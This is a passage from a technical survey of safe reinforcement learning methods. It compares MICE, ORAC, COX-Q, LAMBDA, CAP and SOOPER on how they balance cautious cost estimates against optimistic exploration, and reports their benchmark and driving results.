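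The timing of the warning also matters. When Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, warnings limited to the last five moves before failure sometimes came too late for it to recover, so they extended the warnings to the last 20. MICE stores only the states in which a cost occurs and relies on bootstrapping to raise the predicted cost of earlier states. Gao and colleagues suggest storing any state whose expected cumulative cost exceeds a threshold, mainly to cope with noisy cost signals. This would also add earlier states to the memory, but if the expected cost came from a biased critic, the memory could miss the states whose cost the critic underestimates.

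The memory can also make the agent too cautious in places where it has already learned to act safely. Suppose the only route to a goal passes close to an obstacle, and the robot has learned to drive through safely after a few collisions. With plenty of data on that passage, an ensemble's cost estimates would be low and nearly identical, so it would add almost nothing to them. MICE still adds a cost to every state near the remembered collisions, whether the robot is steering towards the obstacle or away from it, until β falls or the collisions leave the memory.

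For tasks such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from existing datasets so that the agent could avoid known types of accident without having one first. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* adds that the idea could in principle work with off-policy algorithms, whose replay buffers could supply older unsafe states as well as recent ones, although adjusting β would still require fresh episodes from the current policy.

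## Pessimistic learning with optimistic exploration: ORAC and COX-Q

A pessimistic cost estimate can stop an agent from trying safe actions, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Two off-policy methods, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic) and COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), address this by training the policy on cautious estimates and using optimistic ones to choose which actions to try.

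### One estimate to learn from and another to explore with

Suppose driving through a gap between two obstacles has a true discounted cost of 1.5, under the robot's limit of 2.5, but the robot has done it only a few times. Four critics predict costs of 1.2, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.2, with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.76. CAL's bound at k = 0.5 is 2.58, which is above the limit, so the policy learns to avoid the gap. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean instead gives 1.44. A robot that explored with this lower estimate would drive through the gap, and the new data would move the predictions towards 1.5 and bring CAL's bound below the limit.

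But the gap might really be dangerous. If its true cost were 4, the critics could still make the same four predictions, and the robot would discover the error by colliding. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge et al., 2024) describes the same trade-off without a cost limit, where pessimism can leave an agent exploring too little and optimism can make it take excessive risks.

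Both methods build on Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning introduced in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019). SAC and TD3 use the lower of two reward predictions. Ciosek and colleagues point out that this low estimate can have a false peak, and that the policy then concentrates its actions around the peak and rarely samples the ones that would reveal the error. They call this pessimistic underexploration and report evidence of it on the simulated Ant.

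OAC still trains the policy on the low estimate, but a separate exploration policy chooses the actions that the agent takes while gathering data. The exploration policy uses an upper bound on reward, which is the mean of the two predictions plus a multiple of their standard deviation. It has the same spread as the learned policy, but its mean action shifts in a direction that increases the upper bound:

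exploration mean = policy mean + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here g is the gradient of the upper bound with respect to the action, Σ is the policy's covariance, and δ limits the KL divergence between the two policies. For a one-dimensional action, the mean shifts by √(2δ) standard deviations, so δ = 0.5 shifts it by one standard deviation. The algorithm recalculates the shift at every step and never uses the upper bound in a training target, so the optimism doesn't compound through bootstrapping.

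### How ORAC explores

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) combined OAC's exploration with WCSAC. The learned policy satisfies WCSAC's constraint on the CVaR, the average cost over the worst outcomes. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Dann and colleagues, 2020) had already used optimism to learn CVaR policies quickly, but it optimized the CVaR of the return and had no separate cost limit.

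ORAC trains several quantile critics for cost, usually five. For exploration, it takes the mean of the critics' predictions for each quantile, subtracts β_C standard deviations, and averages the results over the upper tail. The estimate is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty because disagreement between critics lowers it. It remains cautious about randomness in the outcomes because the average covers only the worst of them.

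The exploration policy shifts its mean action to increase

(upper bound on reward) − λ̄ × (lower bound on tail cost)

where λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − lower bound on tail cost)). With λ = 0.5 and a limit of 2.5, a lower bound of 2.9 gives a weight of 0.9, and a lower bound of 2.2 gives 0.2. At 2.0 or below, the weight is zero and exploration follows reward alone. This is the effective weight of an augmented Lagrangian with ρ = 1, applied to an optimistic cost.

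In the main experiments, the shift moves the mean by four of the policy's standard deviations at the start of training and falls steadily to zero by the end. Exploration is also more optimistic about reward than about cost, with a multiple of 4 for the reward bound and 1 for the cost bound on most tasks.

This design does not limit the cost incurred while gathering data. The multiplier λ depends on the estimated tail cost of the *learned* policy, but the exploration policy takes the actions. If exploration leads to more collisions but the critics correctly predict that the learned policy would avoid them, λ need not rise. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC, like WCSAC, doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe once deployed. They suggest that future versions switch between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its cost limit.

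### What ORAC's exploration achieved

The clearest evidence comes from GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. The short route costs 4.7 on average if a guard is present in 15% of episodes and 3.8 if one is present in 10%, so a constraint on the average cost permits it in both cases. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short route cost 20, so an agent trained with α = 0.05 should take the long one.

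SAC-Lag never chose the long route. WCSAC found it in six of ten runs with the more frequent guard and in three of ten with the rarer one. In the other runs, it could get stuck and take neither route. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. McCarthy and colleagues reason that WCSAC gets stuck because it overestimates the cost of the long route, though they don't report its cost estimates for that route.

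They also report that ORAC learned faster than WCSAC. With the more frequent guard, ORAC took an average of 230,000 steps and WCSAC took 308,000. With the rarer guard, the averages were 263,000 and 425,000. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. When failed runs are excluded, WCSAC was faster with the more frequent guard, at about 180,000 steps to ORAC's 230,000, and ORAC was faster with the rarer guard, at about 204,000 steps to WCSAC's 250,000. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of a gain in reliability than of a gain in speed.

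Early agents often stopped in the upper right corner of the maze, so McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward there to encourage them to explore the long route.

The benefit was much smaller on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The next table shows averages over ten seeds after 5 million steps, with a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode. The tail cost is the average cost over the worst quarter of episodes for agents trained with α = 0.25, and over the worst half for SAC-Lag and agents trained with α = 0.5.

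| Method | PointGoal1: reward / mean cost / tail cost | PointButton1: reward / mean cost / tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 35.1 / 15.5 / 25.4 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 29.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 12.7 |

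Most differences between ORAC and WCSAC are smaller than the spread between seeds. On PointButton1 with α = 0.5, ORAC's tail cost was within the limit and WCSAC's was not, but the standard deviations were 3.5 and 2.8. With α = 0.25, neither was within the limit.

A change to the CVaR calculation made a bigger difference. WCSAC averages the predicted quantiles in the tail, but both methods in the table use another form of the same quantity:

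CVaR = min over b of b + E[max(0, cost − b)] / α

For a fixed b, this is an ordinary average, which McCarthy and colleagues argue is easier to optimise. With five seeds and α = 0.5, it lowered WCSAC's tail cost from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1.

The ablations are noisy too. Some used only four seeds, and the ranking of ORAC and WCSAC changed with the number of cost critics. On PointButton1 with α = 0.5, ORAC had a lower tail cost than WCSAC with two critics (9.9 against 15.5) but a higher one with three (14.6 against 10.8). ORAC's best result came with eight critics and α = 0.25, with a reward of 12.7 against WCSAC's 6.7 and a tail cost of 8.2 against 12.0.

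ORAC also did somewhat better than WCSAC in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's temperature and battery through random power cuts. With a cost limit of 720 per month and α = 0.05, ORAC's reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC. Their tail costs were almost the same, at 703 and 700. SAC-Lag's reward was far higher, at −606, but its tail cost was 861.

### COX-Q's direction of exploration

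Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) introduced COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* to keep the cost incurred during data collection within the limit as well. Like ORAC, it shifts the policy's mean action using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of tail cost. It first chooses the direction of the shift and then sets its size.

In the main text, if the critics' mean predicted cost is within the limit, the agent explores in the direction that increases the reward bound. The pseudocode also subtracts λ times the cost gradient in this case. If the predicted cost is over the limit, the agent starts from the direction g_r − λg_c, where g_r and g_c are the gradients of the reward and cost bounds with respect to the action. If a small step in that direction would lower the reward bound or raise the cost bound, the agent uses the closest direction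 that does neither.

Suppose the robot's action consists of a forward speed and a sideways movement, which vary equally and independently. The reward gradient is (3, 2), the cost gradient is (2, 0) and λ = 0.5, so the combined direction is (2, 2). Moving that way speeds the robot up towards an obstacle and raises the predicted cost. COX-Q removes the forward part and leaves (0, 2), so the robot tries moving further sideways at its current speed. This still raises the reward bound without changing the cost bound.

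ORAC would keep the combined direction, with its own weight on cost. Exploration can therefore take the robot further into danger when the weight is low, or give up reward for small reductions in cost when the weight is high. COX-Q excludes both outcomes, at least according to the critics' estimates.

### A step limited by the remaining budget

To set the length of the step, COX-Q uses the critics' mean cost instead of the optimistic bound. Let r be the remaining budget, d minus the mean predicted cost, and let s be the predicted rise in cost per unit of step. If η is the longest step that the KL limit allows, the rule is:

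- take the full step η if s is negative;
- take min(η, r/s) if s is positive and r is not negative;
- take no step otherwise.

For example, if the robot's cost limit is 2.5 and the critics predict a mean cost of 2.1, then r = 0.4. If each unit of the step raises the predicted cost by 0.2, a full step of η = 3 units would raise it to 2.7. The algorithm therefore stops after 0.4/0.2 = 2 units, where the predicted cost reaches the limit of 2.5.

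This protection depends on how accurate the cost estimate is. If the critics' predictions are 0.4 too low, the robot's true cost is already 2.5 before the step and about 2.9 after it, so there was no budget left for the rule to use.

When the predicted cost is already over the limit, the rule allows either a full step or none. In the sideways example, the chosen direction leaves the cost bound unchanged, but the mean cost may still change slightly, and the rule allows the full step if it falls and no step if it rises. Li and colleagues note a similar problem near the best policy, where the gradients are close to zero and changes in their sign turn the exploration into extra random noise.

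The algorithm therefore also adjusts the maximum step during training. It averages the cost of recently stored environment steps and compares the average with the limit. This is meant to lengthen the maximum step when the average is below the limit and shorten it when the average is above, but the printed objective would do the reverse and probably has a sign error. The adjustment uses measured costs instead of the critics' estimates, but it reacts only after the agent has incurred those costs.

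### Critics that drop the lowest cost quantiles

COX-Q takes its critics from Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), which one version of AEC also used. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced TQC to correct reward estimates that are too high. The method pools the quantiles that all the critics predict for the next state, sorts them and drops the highest, typically about 8%. The rest form the training target for every critic. For cost, COX-Q drops the lowest quantiles instead, which raises the target.

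Suppose two cost critics predict five quantiles each, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the second. The average of all ten is 2.5. Dropping the lowest one raises the average to 2.78, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 3.0. Taking the maximum of the two critics' averages also gives 3.0, so it would allow only the larger correction. Kuznetsov and colleagues make this argument about taking the minimum for rewards, and add that the minimum wastes the information in all the other critics. In a test problem with a single state, TQC had less bias and variance than averaging or taking the minimum.

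The truncation is applied to the training target, so its effect compounds through bootstrapping. It also removes low-cost outcomes that really occur. If an action has a cost of 0 or 50 with equal probability and every critic has learned this, CAL's bound is 25. Dropping the lowest fifth of the quantiles gives an estimate of about 31, which more data would not reduce. Truncation therefore adds a margin for randomness in the outcomes, as WCSAC does, and also corrects for critic errors.

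Li and colleagues used cost truncation only on the velocity tasks. On navigation tasks, where rewards and costs are rare, they found that dropping many quantiles slowed learning, so they pooled all the quantiles and used a CVaR-based upper bound to update the policy and the multiplier. They didn't drop any cost quantiles in the driving experiments either, so good results on navigation and driving aren't evidence that dropping the lowest cost quantiles works.

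### Results on velocity tasks

The velocity tasks used four robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid) and ten seeds. COX-Q earned high rewards in fewer steps than the on-policy methods, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Its training cost stayed close to the limit on every task, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. Every baseline's training cost was higher on at least one task. The main text gives the limit as 5 per episode but the appendix gives it as 25, so it is unclear how strict the limit was.

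No baseline learned to make Humanoid run fast enough to reach the speed limit. Low costs on that task therefore say little about safety.

Two ablations separate the effect of the critics from that of exploration. One used the pooled quantile critics without optimistic exploration, and the other added ORAC's exploration to the same critics. Both earned more reward than the baselines, so Li and colleagues credit the critics with most of the reward gain. Exploration mainly affected the training cost. Both ORAC's and COX-Q's exploration raised this cost, but with COX-Q's it stayed within the budget.

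The comparison with CAL is limited because CAL ran at an update-to-data ratio of 1, whereas Wu and colleagues usually used 20. Li and colleagues explain that Wu and colleagues' experiments didn't have sparse costs. They say that with costs of 0 or 1, many updates per sample quickly make CAL too cautious and hold back its reward. The lower ratio may be fairer for these tasks, but the results don't show how CAL performs at a higher one.

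ORAC's code wasn't available, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version. On the velocity and driving tasks, they couldn't find settings that made the original design stable, so they combined ORAC's exploration with COX-Q's critics instead.

### Navigation and the bias that remains

On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the off-policy baselines. Its lead was largest on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit. The on-policy baselines also met the limit but earned far less reward.

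The exploration rule contributed little to this. COX-Q performed about as well when its rule was replaced with ORAC's or removed. During the first 200,000 steps, the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1. Li and colleagues suggest that with few obstacles and rare signals, most gradients are close to zero and their directions are largely random. The predicted cost was also above the limit early in training, which kept the exploration steps short.

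The COX-Q experiments measured bias by comparing the cost critics' predictions with the costs recorded in evaluation episodes. COX-Q's estimates were too low early in training, when both training and test costs exceeded the limit. The bias then moved towards zero on all five tasks. The baselines' estimates either stayed too high or were unstable.

From this, Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is the underestimated cumulative cost, not the exploration rule. To help the critics learn more from rare events, they propose replaying informative experiences more often or relabelling past attempts with goals the agent did reach, neither of which depends on the critics disagreeing.

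Optimistic exploration was originally meant to correct cost estimates that are too high. On these navigation tasks the early estimates were too low, so the learned policy was already taking actions that the agent had wrongly judged safe. Extra optimism about cost can help with that problem only by collecting more data.

### Autonomous driving

The driving experiments used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway or make an unprotected left turn at an intersection or a T-junction. An episode timed out if the car hadn't reached its goal after 60 seconds. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The limit on episode cost was 0.01, which permits about one such event in 1,000 episodes.

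Li and colleagues had also tried giving collisions a higher cost than other violations. The car then learned to drive off the road, which had a lower cost, without learning to avoid the collision.

Each method was trained for 512,000 steps and tested in 2,000 episodes. Unsafe training events are collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario | Measure | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
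|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe training events | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe training events | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
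| | Unsafe training events | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL in overtaking and at the intersection, and about 40% fewer at the T-junction. ORAC had almost the same number of collisions as COX-Q in overtaking, in large part because 44% of its runs timed out before it completed the manoeuvre. Of the runs that did not time out, 8.7% ended in a collision, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q.

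During training, ORAC had about twice as many unsafe events as SAC-Lag in every scenario, which fits the ORAC paper's caveat that the method doesn't constrain the cost incurred while gathering data. COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events than ORAC. Since both used the same type of critic here, the difference probably comes from the exploration rule.

CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, had the fewest unsafe training events in all three scenarios. At the intersection it had 739, compared with 1,123 for COX-Q. COX-Q had 11 fewer collisions than CAL in 2,000 test runs, but 384 more unsafe events during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it wouldn't be for a physical car unless the learned policy then drove long enough for its lower collision rate to offset the extra unsafe events.

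Each method was trained with one random seed because training took so long. The 2,000 test episodes measure each trained policy fairly well, but they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Even for these two policies, the difference between 12 collisions and ORAC's 18 could be due to chance.

None of the methods came close to meeting the limit, which would permit about two unsafe events in 2,000 runs. COX-Q had 14 unsafe events at the intersection, 21 at the T-junction and 103 in overtaking, including departures from the road. Li and colleagues attribute the poor overtaking results to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling.

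They chose the near-zero limit so that the car would stay over it throughout training and the gradients would conflict more often. They also turned off the automatic adjustment of the maximum step, which would have shrunk the step to zero. Because there is no budget left to divide, the experiment tests COX-Q's choice of direction and its avoidance of steps that raise the predicted cost, but not the budget-limited step from the robot example.

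### Critics that agree too easily

Li and colleagues say COX-Q's main weakness is that its uncertainty estimate may be unreliable. The critics learn from the same pooled target, so their updates are highly correlated, and their predictions may agree even for actions that barely appear in the data.

If all the critics overestimate the cost of a safe action, the lower bound stays high and the agent has no reason to try it, while the step rule permits a dangerous action if they all underestimate its cost. To reduce this false agreement, Li and colleagues suggest adding a different fixed random function to each critic, or training the critics to represent the cost distribution in different ways, so that their predictions differ where data are scarce.

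## Adding a learned model's uncertainty to the cost: LAMBDA, CAP and SOOPER

A learned model of the environment avoids the shared training target that can make the estimates of COX-Q's critics too similar. The model predicts the next state, reward and cost one step at a time, and it learns from steps the agent actually took. The agent can then practise inside the model, where a collision does no harm, so it needs fewer real steps.

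But a policy trained in a model also learns to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a gap is clear, the policy learns to drive through it. Pessimistic model-based methods guard against this by replacing the cost with a surrogate:

surrogate cost = c(s, a) + κ u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty about the step, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy must keep the surrogate's expected total, calculated in the model, below d. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the counterpart for rewards, which subtracts the penalty from each imagined reward.

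### How large the penalty must be

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy's expected cost in reality with its expected cost in the model. The two differ only because the model gets the probabilities of the next state wrong, and each such error matters only as far as it changes the cost that follows:

real cost − modelled cost = γ × sum of [average V_c(s′) in reality − average V_c(s′) in the model]

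V_c(s′) is the policy's real future cost from the next state s′. The sum is the expected discounted total over the steps the policy takes in the model.

Suppose the model overlooks a 1% chance that the robot skids into a corner where its future cost is 20 higher. The bracket is then 0.2 at each step with that risk, so a penalty of about 0.2 per step would cancel the error.

In practice, nobody knows how bad the overlooked corner is, so the general bound assumes the worst. If future costs never exceed B, and u is never smaller than the model's error in the probabilities, each bracket is at most Bu. This gives

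real cost ≤ expected discounted sum, in the model, of c + γBu

A weight of κ = γB is therefore large enough, and any policy that keeps this surrogate within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, B is 100 and κ is 99. The overlooked skid would then add 0.99 to each risky step instead of 0.2.

The robot's limit allows an average surrogate cost of 0.025 per step. With such a penalty, even a policy with no collisions would meet that limit only if the model's average error were below 0.00025. Ma and colleagues also give a formula for u that depends on how often the agent has tried an action in a state. Their gridworld experiment collected 15,000 steps on a grid of 64 cells with four actions, or an average of about 59 steps for each pair of cell and action. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a u of about 1.16 after 59 visits, which is more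 than the largest possible error in a probability, 1.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derive a weight for continuous states, where u is the size of the model's uncertainty about the next state:

κ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

C is an upper bound on the cost of a step, n is the number of state dimensions, and β is the number of standard deviations by which the true next state may differ from the prediction. The weight is larger when the environment's noise σ is small. An error of 0.1 in a robot's predicted position hardly matters if random noise moves the robot by 1, but if the noise is 0.01, the error is ten times as large as the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940.

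Both derivations require that u covers the model's real error. If several models agree on a wrong prediction, u is close to zero and no weight makes the surrogate an upper bound. Practical algorithms also use far smaller penalties than the theory requires, so the guarantee no longer holds and experiments are needed to show that the penalty is large enough.

### LAMBDA: the highest cost among five models

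LAMBDA has no explicit penalty term. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, train a model on images from the robot's camera and record how its weights vary during training. From that record they draw five plausible versions of the model. Each version simulates the same policy for 15 steps, and critics estimate the rewards and costs beyond that. LAMBDA then solves

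maximise the highest J_r among the models, subject to the highest J_c among the models ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the policy's expected reward and cost. If the five models predict discounted costs of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9, their mean of 2.24 is within the robot's limit of 2.5, but LAMBDA uses 2.9. The gap between the highest estimate and the mean does the work of κu. For independent, normally distributed errors, it averages 1.16 standard deviations.

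The highest reward and the highest cost may come from different models, such as one in which the gap is clear and one in which an obstacle blocks it. The policy therefore has a reason to try promising behaviour, as in ORAC, but only where all five models predict an acceptable cost.

The multiplier responds to the highest cost estimate:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(highest J_c − d))

The policy update uses the same estimate in an augmented Lagrangian, which includes the quadratic penalty that CAL also uses. LAMBDA also trains its critics on the highest estimates, so some of the pessimism compounds. Because unsafe steps are rare, LAMBDA gives them extra weight when it trains the model to predict costs.

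As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds and the usual cost limit of 25, or 0.025 per step.

| Task | Training steps | Reward | Test cost | Training cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
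| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA's test cost was within the limit on every task, which no baseline achieved. Its training cost exceeded the permitted rate on every task except PointPush1, where the robot never learned to push the box to the goal. On average, LAMBDA's cost rate during training was 47% of plain PPO's, compared with 41% for PPO-Lag. Its pessimism therefore did not make individual training steps safer than PPO-Lag's ordinary multiplier did.

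LAMBDA's advantage during training comes from taking fewer steps. On PointGoal1 it spent about 34,000 steps in unsafe contact, compared with 250,000 for an on-policy agent running exactly at the cost limit for 10 million steps. LAMBDA's high cost rate may be partly due to λ starting at one millionth and ρ even lower, so the cost estimate, however pessimistic, has almost no influence on the policy at first.

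The reward comparison depends heavily on one task, DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA earned 5.4 times plain PPO's reward. LAMBDA's ratio to PPO averages 1.53 across all six tasks but 0.75 without DoggoGoal1. CPO's average without that task is 0.98, although CPO exceeded the cost limit on every task.

In another test, As and colleagues replaced the highest estimates with averages over the five models. LAMBDA found safer policies with higher rewards than this version, which failed to solve PointButton1. The change removes both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so the comparison can't separate their effects. LAMBDA failed on PointPush1 because the box hid the goal from the camera, and it solved the task safely once the researchers made the box partly transparent.

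### CAP: a penalty weight that follows the measured cost

CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), the method that Ma and colleagues built on their bound, treats κ as something to adjust during training. After each real episode with cost J_c, the update is

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d))

where α is a step size. This is the ordinary dual step with κ in place of λ, so it adjusts the price of uncertainty alone.

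Suppose the model predicts a discounted cost of 2.2 for a route, and the uncertainty along the route adds up to 0.5. With κ = 1 the surrogate is 2.7, so the robot rejects the route. If its next four episodes each have a real cost of 1.5 and α is 0.1, κ falls to 0.6. The surrogate is then 2.5, so the robot can try the route.

CAP needs no Lagrange multiplier because it enforces the cost limit directly. In small grids, it solves a linear program. In continuous tasks, it samples action sequences and simulates them in the model. If enough sequences have a surrogate cost within the limit, the planner keeps those with the highest rewards among them. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest surrogate costs. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process several times before acting.

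On 100 random gridworlds, CAP never exceeded the cost limit in any of its 30 rounds of training. Without a penalty, the same method exceeded it in 10.2 rounds on average. Fixing κ at 0.1 reduced that to 0.7 rounds, but the average reward was 0.454, compared with CAP's 0.494. CAP may have stayed within the limit partly because it starts cautiously. It chooses the initial value of its adaptive κ by halving from 10 until the problem is solvable.

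The next table shows results on HalfCheetah with a speed limit, where the average cost of an episode must not exceed 152. FOCOPS is the algorithm from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*.

| Method | Steps | Reward | Cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, adaptive κ | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| CAP, κ = 0 | 100,000 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 of 100 |
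| CAP, κ = 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70 of 100 |
| CAP, κ = 1 | 100,000 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 of 100 |
| CAP, κ = 10 | 100,000 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 of 100 |
| PPO-Lag | 1 million | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 of 1,000 |

The rows with κ = 0 and κ = 1 differ only in the penalty, which eliminated all 80 violations. The adaptive version also started at κ = 1, and adjusting the weight from there raised the reward by a third while allowing fewer than two violations, so on this task adaptation mainly removed unnecessary caution. The tenfold reduction in steps compared with PPO-Lag and FOCOPS comes largely from having a model at all. Both baselines also had no violations in their first 100,000 steps, because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to cause any.

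CAP did less well on Car-Racing, a driving game played from images. The limit there was zero skids, so the measured cost could never be below the limit and κ could never fall. CAP's car skidded in 93 of 200 training episodes and earned a reward of 21.7. Without a penalty, it skidded in 184 episodes and earned 26.9. PPO-Lag skidded in about 101 of 1,000 episodes, but only because it learned to stand still.

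The two versions of CAP measure the uncertainty u differently. The Car-Racing version uses the disagreement between models, while the HalfCheetah version uses the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This standard deviation includes randomness in the environment, so part of the penalty never disappears, as with WCSAC's margin. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* points out that the variance of an ensemble's predictions can also mix this randomness with the model's own uncertainty.

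### SOOPER: switching to a safe policy

LAMBDA and CAP allow violations while they learn. Wendl and colleagues introduced SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which starts with a prior policy that is already safe but earns little reward. A second policy learns to earn more, and the prior policy takes over when the budget is at risk.

The algorithm uses the surrogate to predict what the *prior* would cost from here on:

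Q(s, a) = expected discounted sum of c + κu, if the agent takes action a and the prior acts afterwards

Before each step t, it checks whether

discounted cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

The agent takes the learned policy's action if the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy, stays within the budget. Otherwise, the prior takes control for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent has used 1.2 of its discounted budget of 2.5. If the estimate is 1.1, the total is 2.3 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 1.5, the total is 2.7 and the prior takes over.

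SOOPER's safety during online learning comes from this switch. It uses no Lagrange multiplier at that stage, and κ (λ_pessimism in the paper) is a fixed weight on uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, if the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds and the prior is safe under every model within those bounds.

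The learned policy trains in the model on reward alone. An imagined episode ends where control would switch to the prior, and the learned policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can earn more by staying in control. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that shrink the penalty. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent's costs stayed high on two tasks.

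The SOOPER paper also adds the switch to CRPO, an existing constrained algorithm that normally has no safety guarantee during learning. The combination stayed safe during learning, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER and had lower final performance. This fits the claim that SOOPER's safety comes from the switch and its reward from training in the model.

In the simulated tests, the agents trained their priors under one set of physical properties and then continued learning under another. The priors came from *SPiDR* (2025), a method for moving policies from simulators to real robots. Training on many randomised simulators alone does not guarantee safety in the real environment, so *SPiDR* adds a cost wherever the simulators disagree about the next state. Across five tasks and five seeds, SOOPER was the only method to stay within the limit throughout training on every task. The other methods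 included a primal-dual algorithm that started from the same priors.

#### More pessimism, less exploration

Wendl and colleagues varied κ on CartpoleSwingup, in which a cart must swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range. Larger values kept the cost within the limit more consistently but reduced performance modestly.

The trade-off arises because a larger κ raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so the agent switches to the prior earlier and collects less data about them. For example, if taking an action and then following the prior has a predicted cost of 0.9 and a total uncertainty of 0.2, the estimated cost is 1.1 at κ = 1 and 1.5 at κ = 3. A robot with 1.3 of its budget left would therefore take the action at κ = 1 but switch to the prior at κ = 3.

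#### A real race car

In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre grew with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also had a cost. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues repeated the run with five seeds.

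A second hardware experiment used a Lagrange multiplier, but only to train the prior. The researchers recorded 25,000 real steps, about ten minutes of driving, and learned a model from them. They then trained a prior in that model with a primal-dual solver, lowering each reward and raising each cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty. SOOPER started from this prior and again improved the reward without exceeding the limit in any of its learning curves, which were averaged over five seeds. The researchers used the same approach on PointGoal1, with 2 million stored steps.

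The simulator-trained policy from the first experiment controlled the ten minutes of driving, so they did not require dangerous trial and error. A team without a simulator would need another safe way to collect the initial data.

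## Proven limits on violation when the multiplier update is pessimistic

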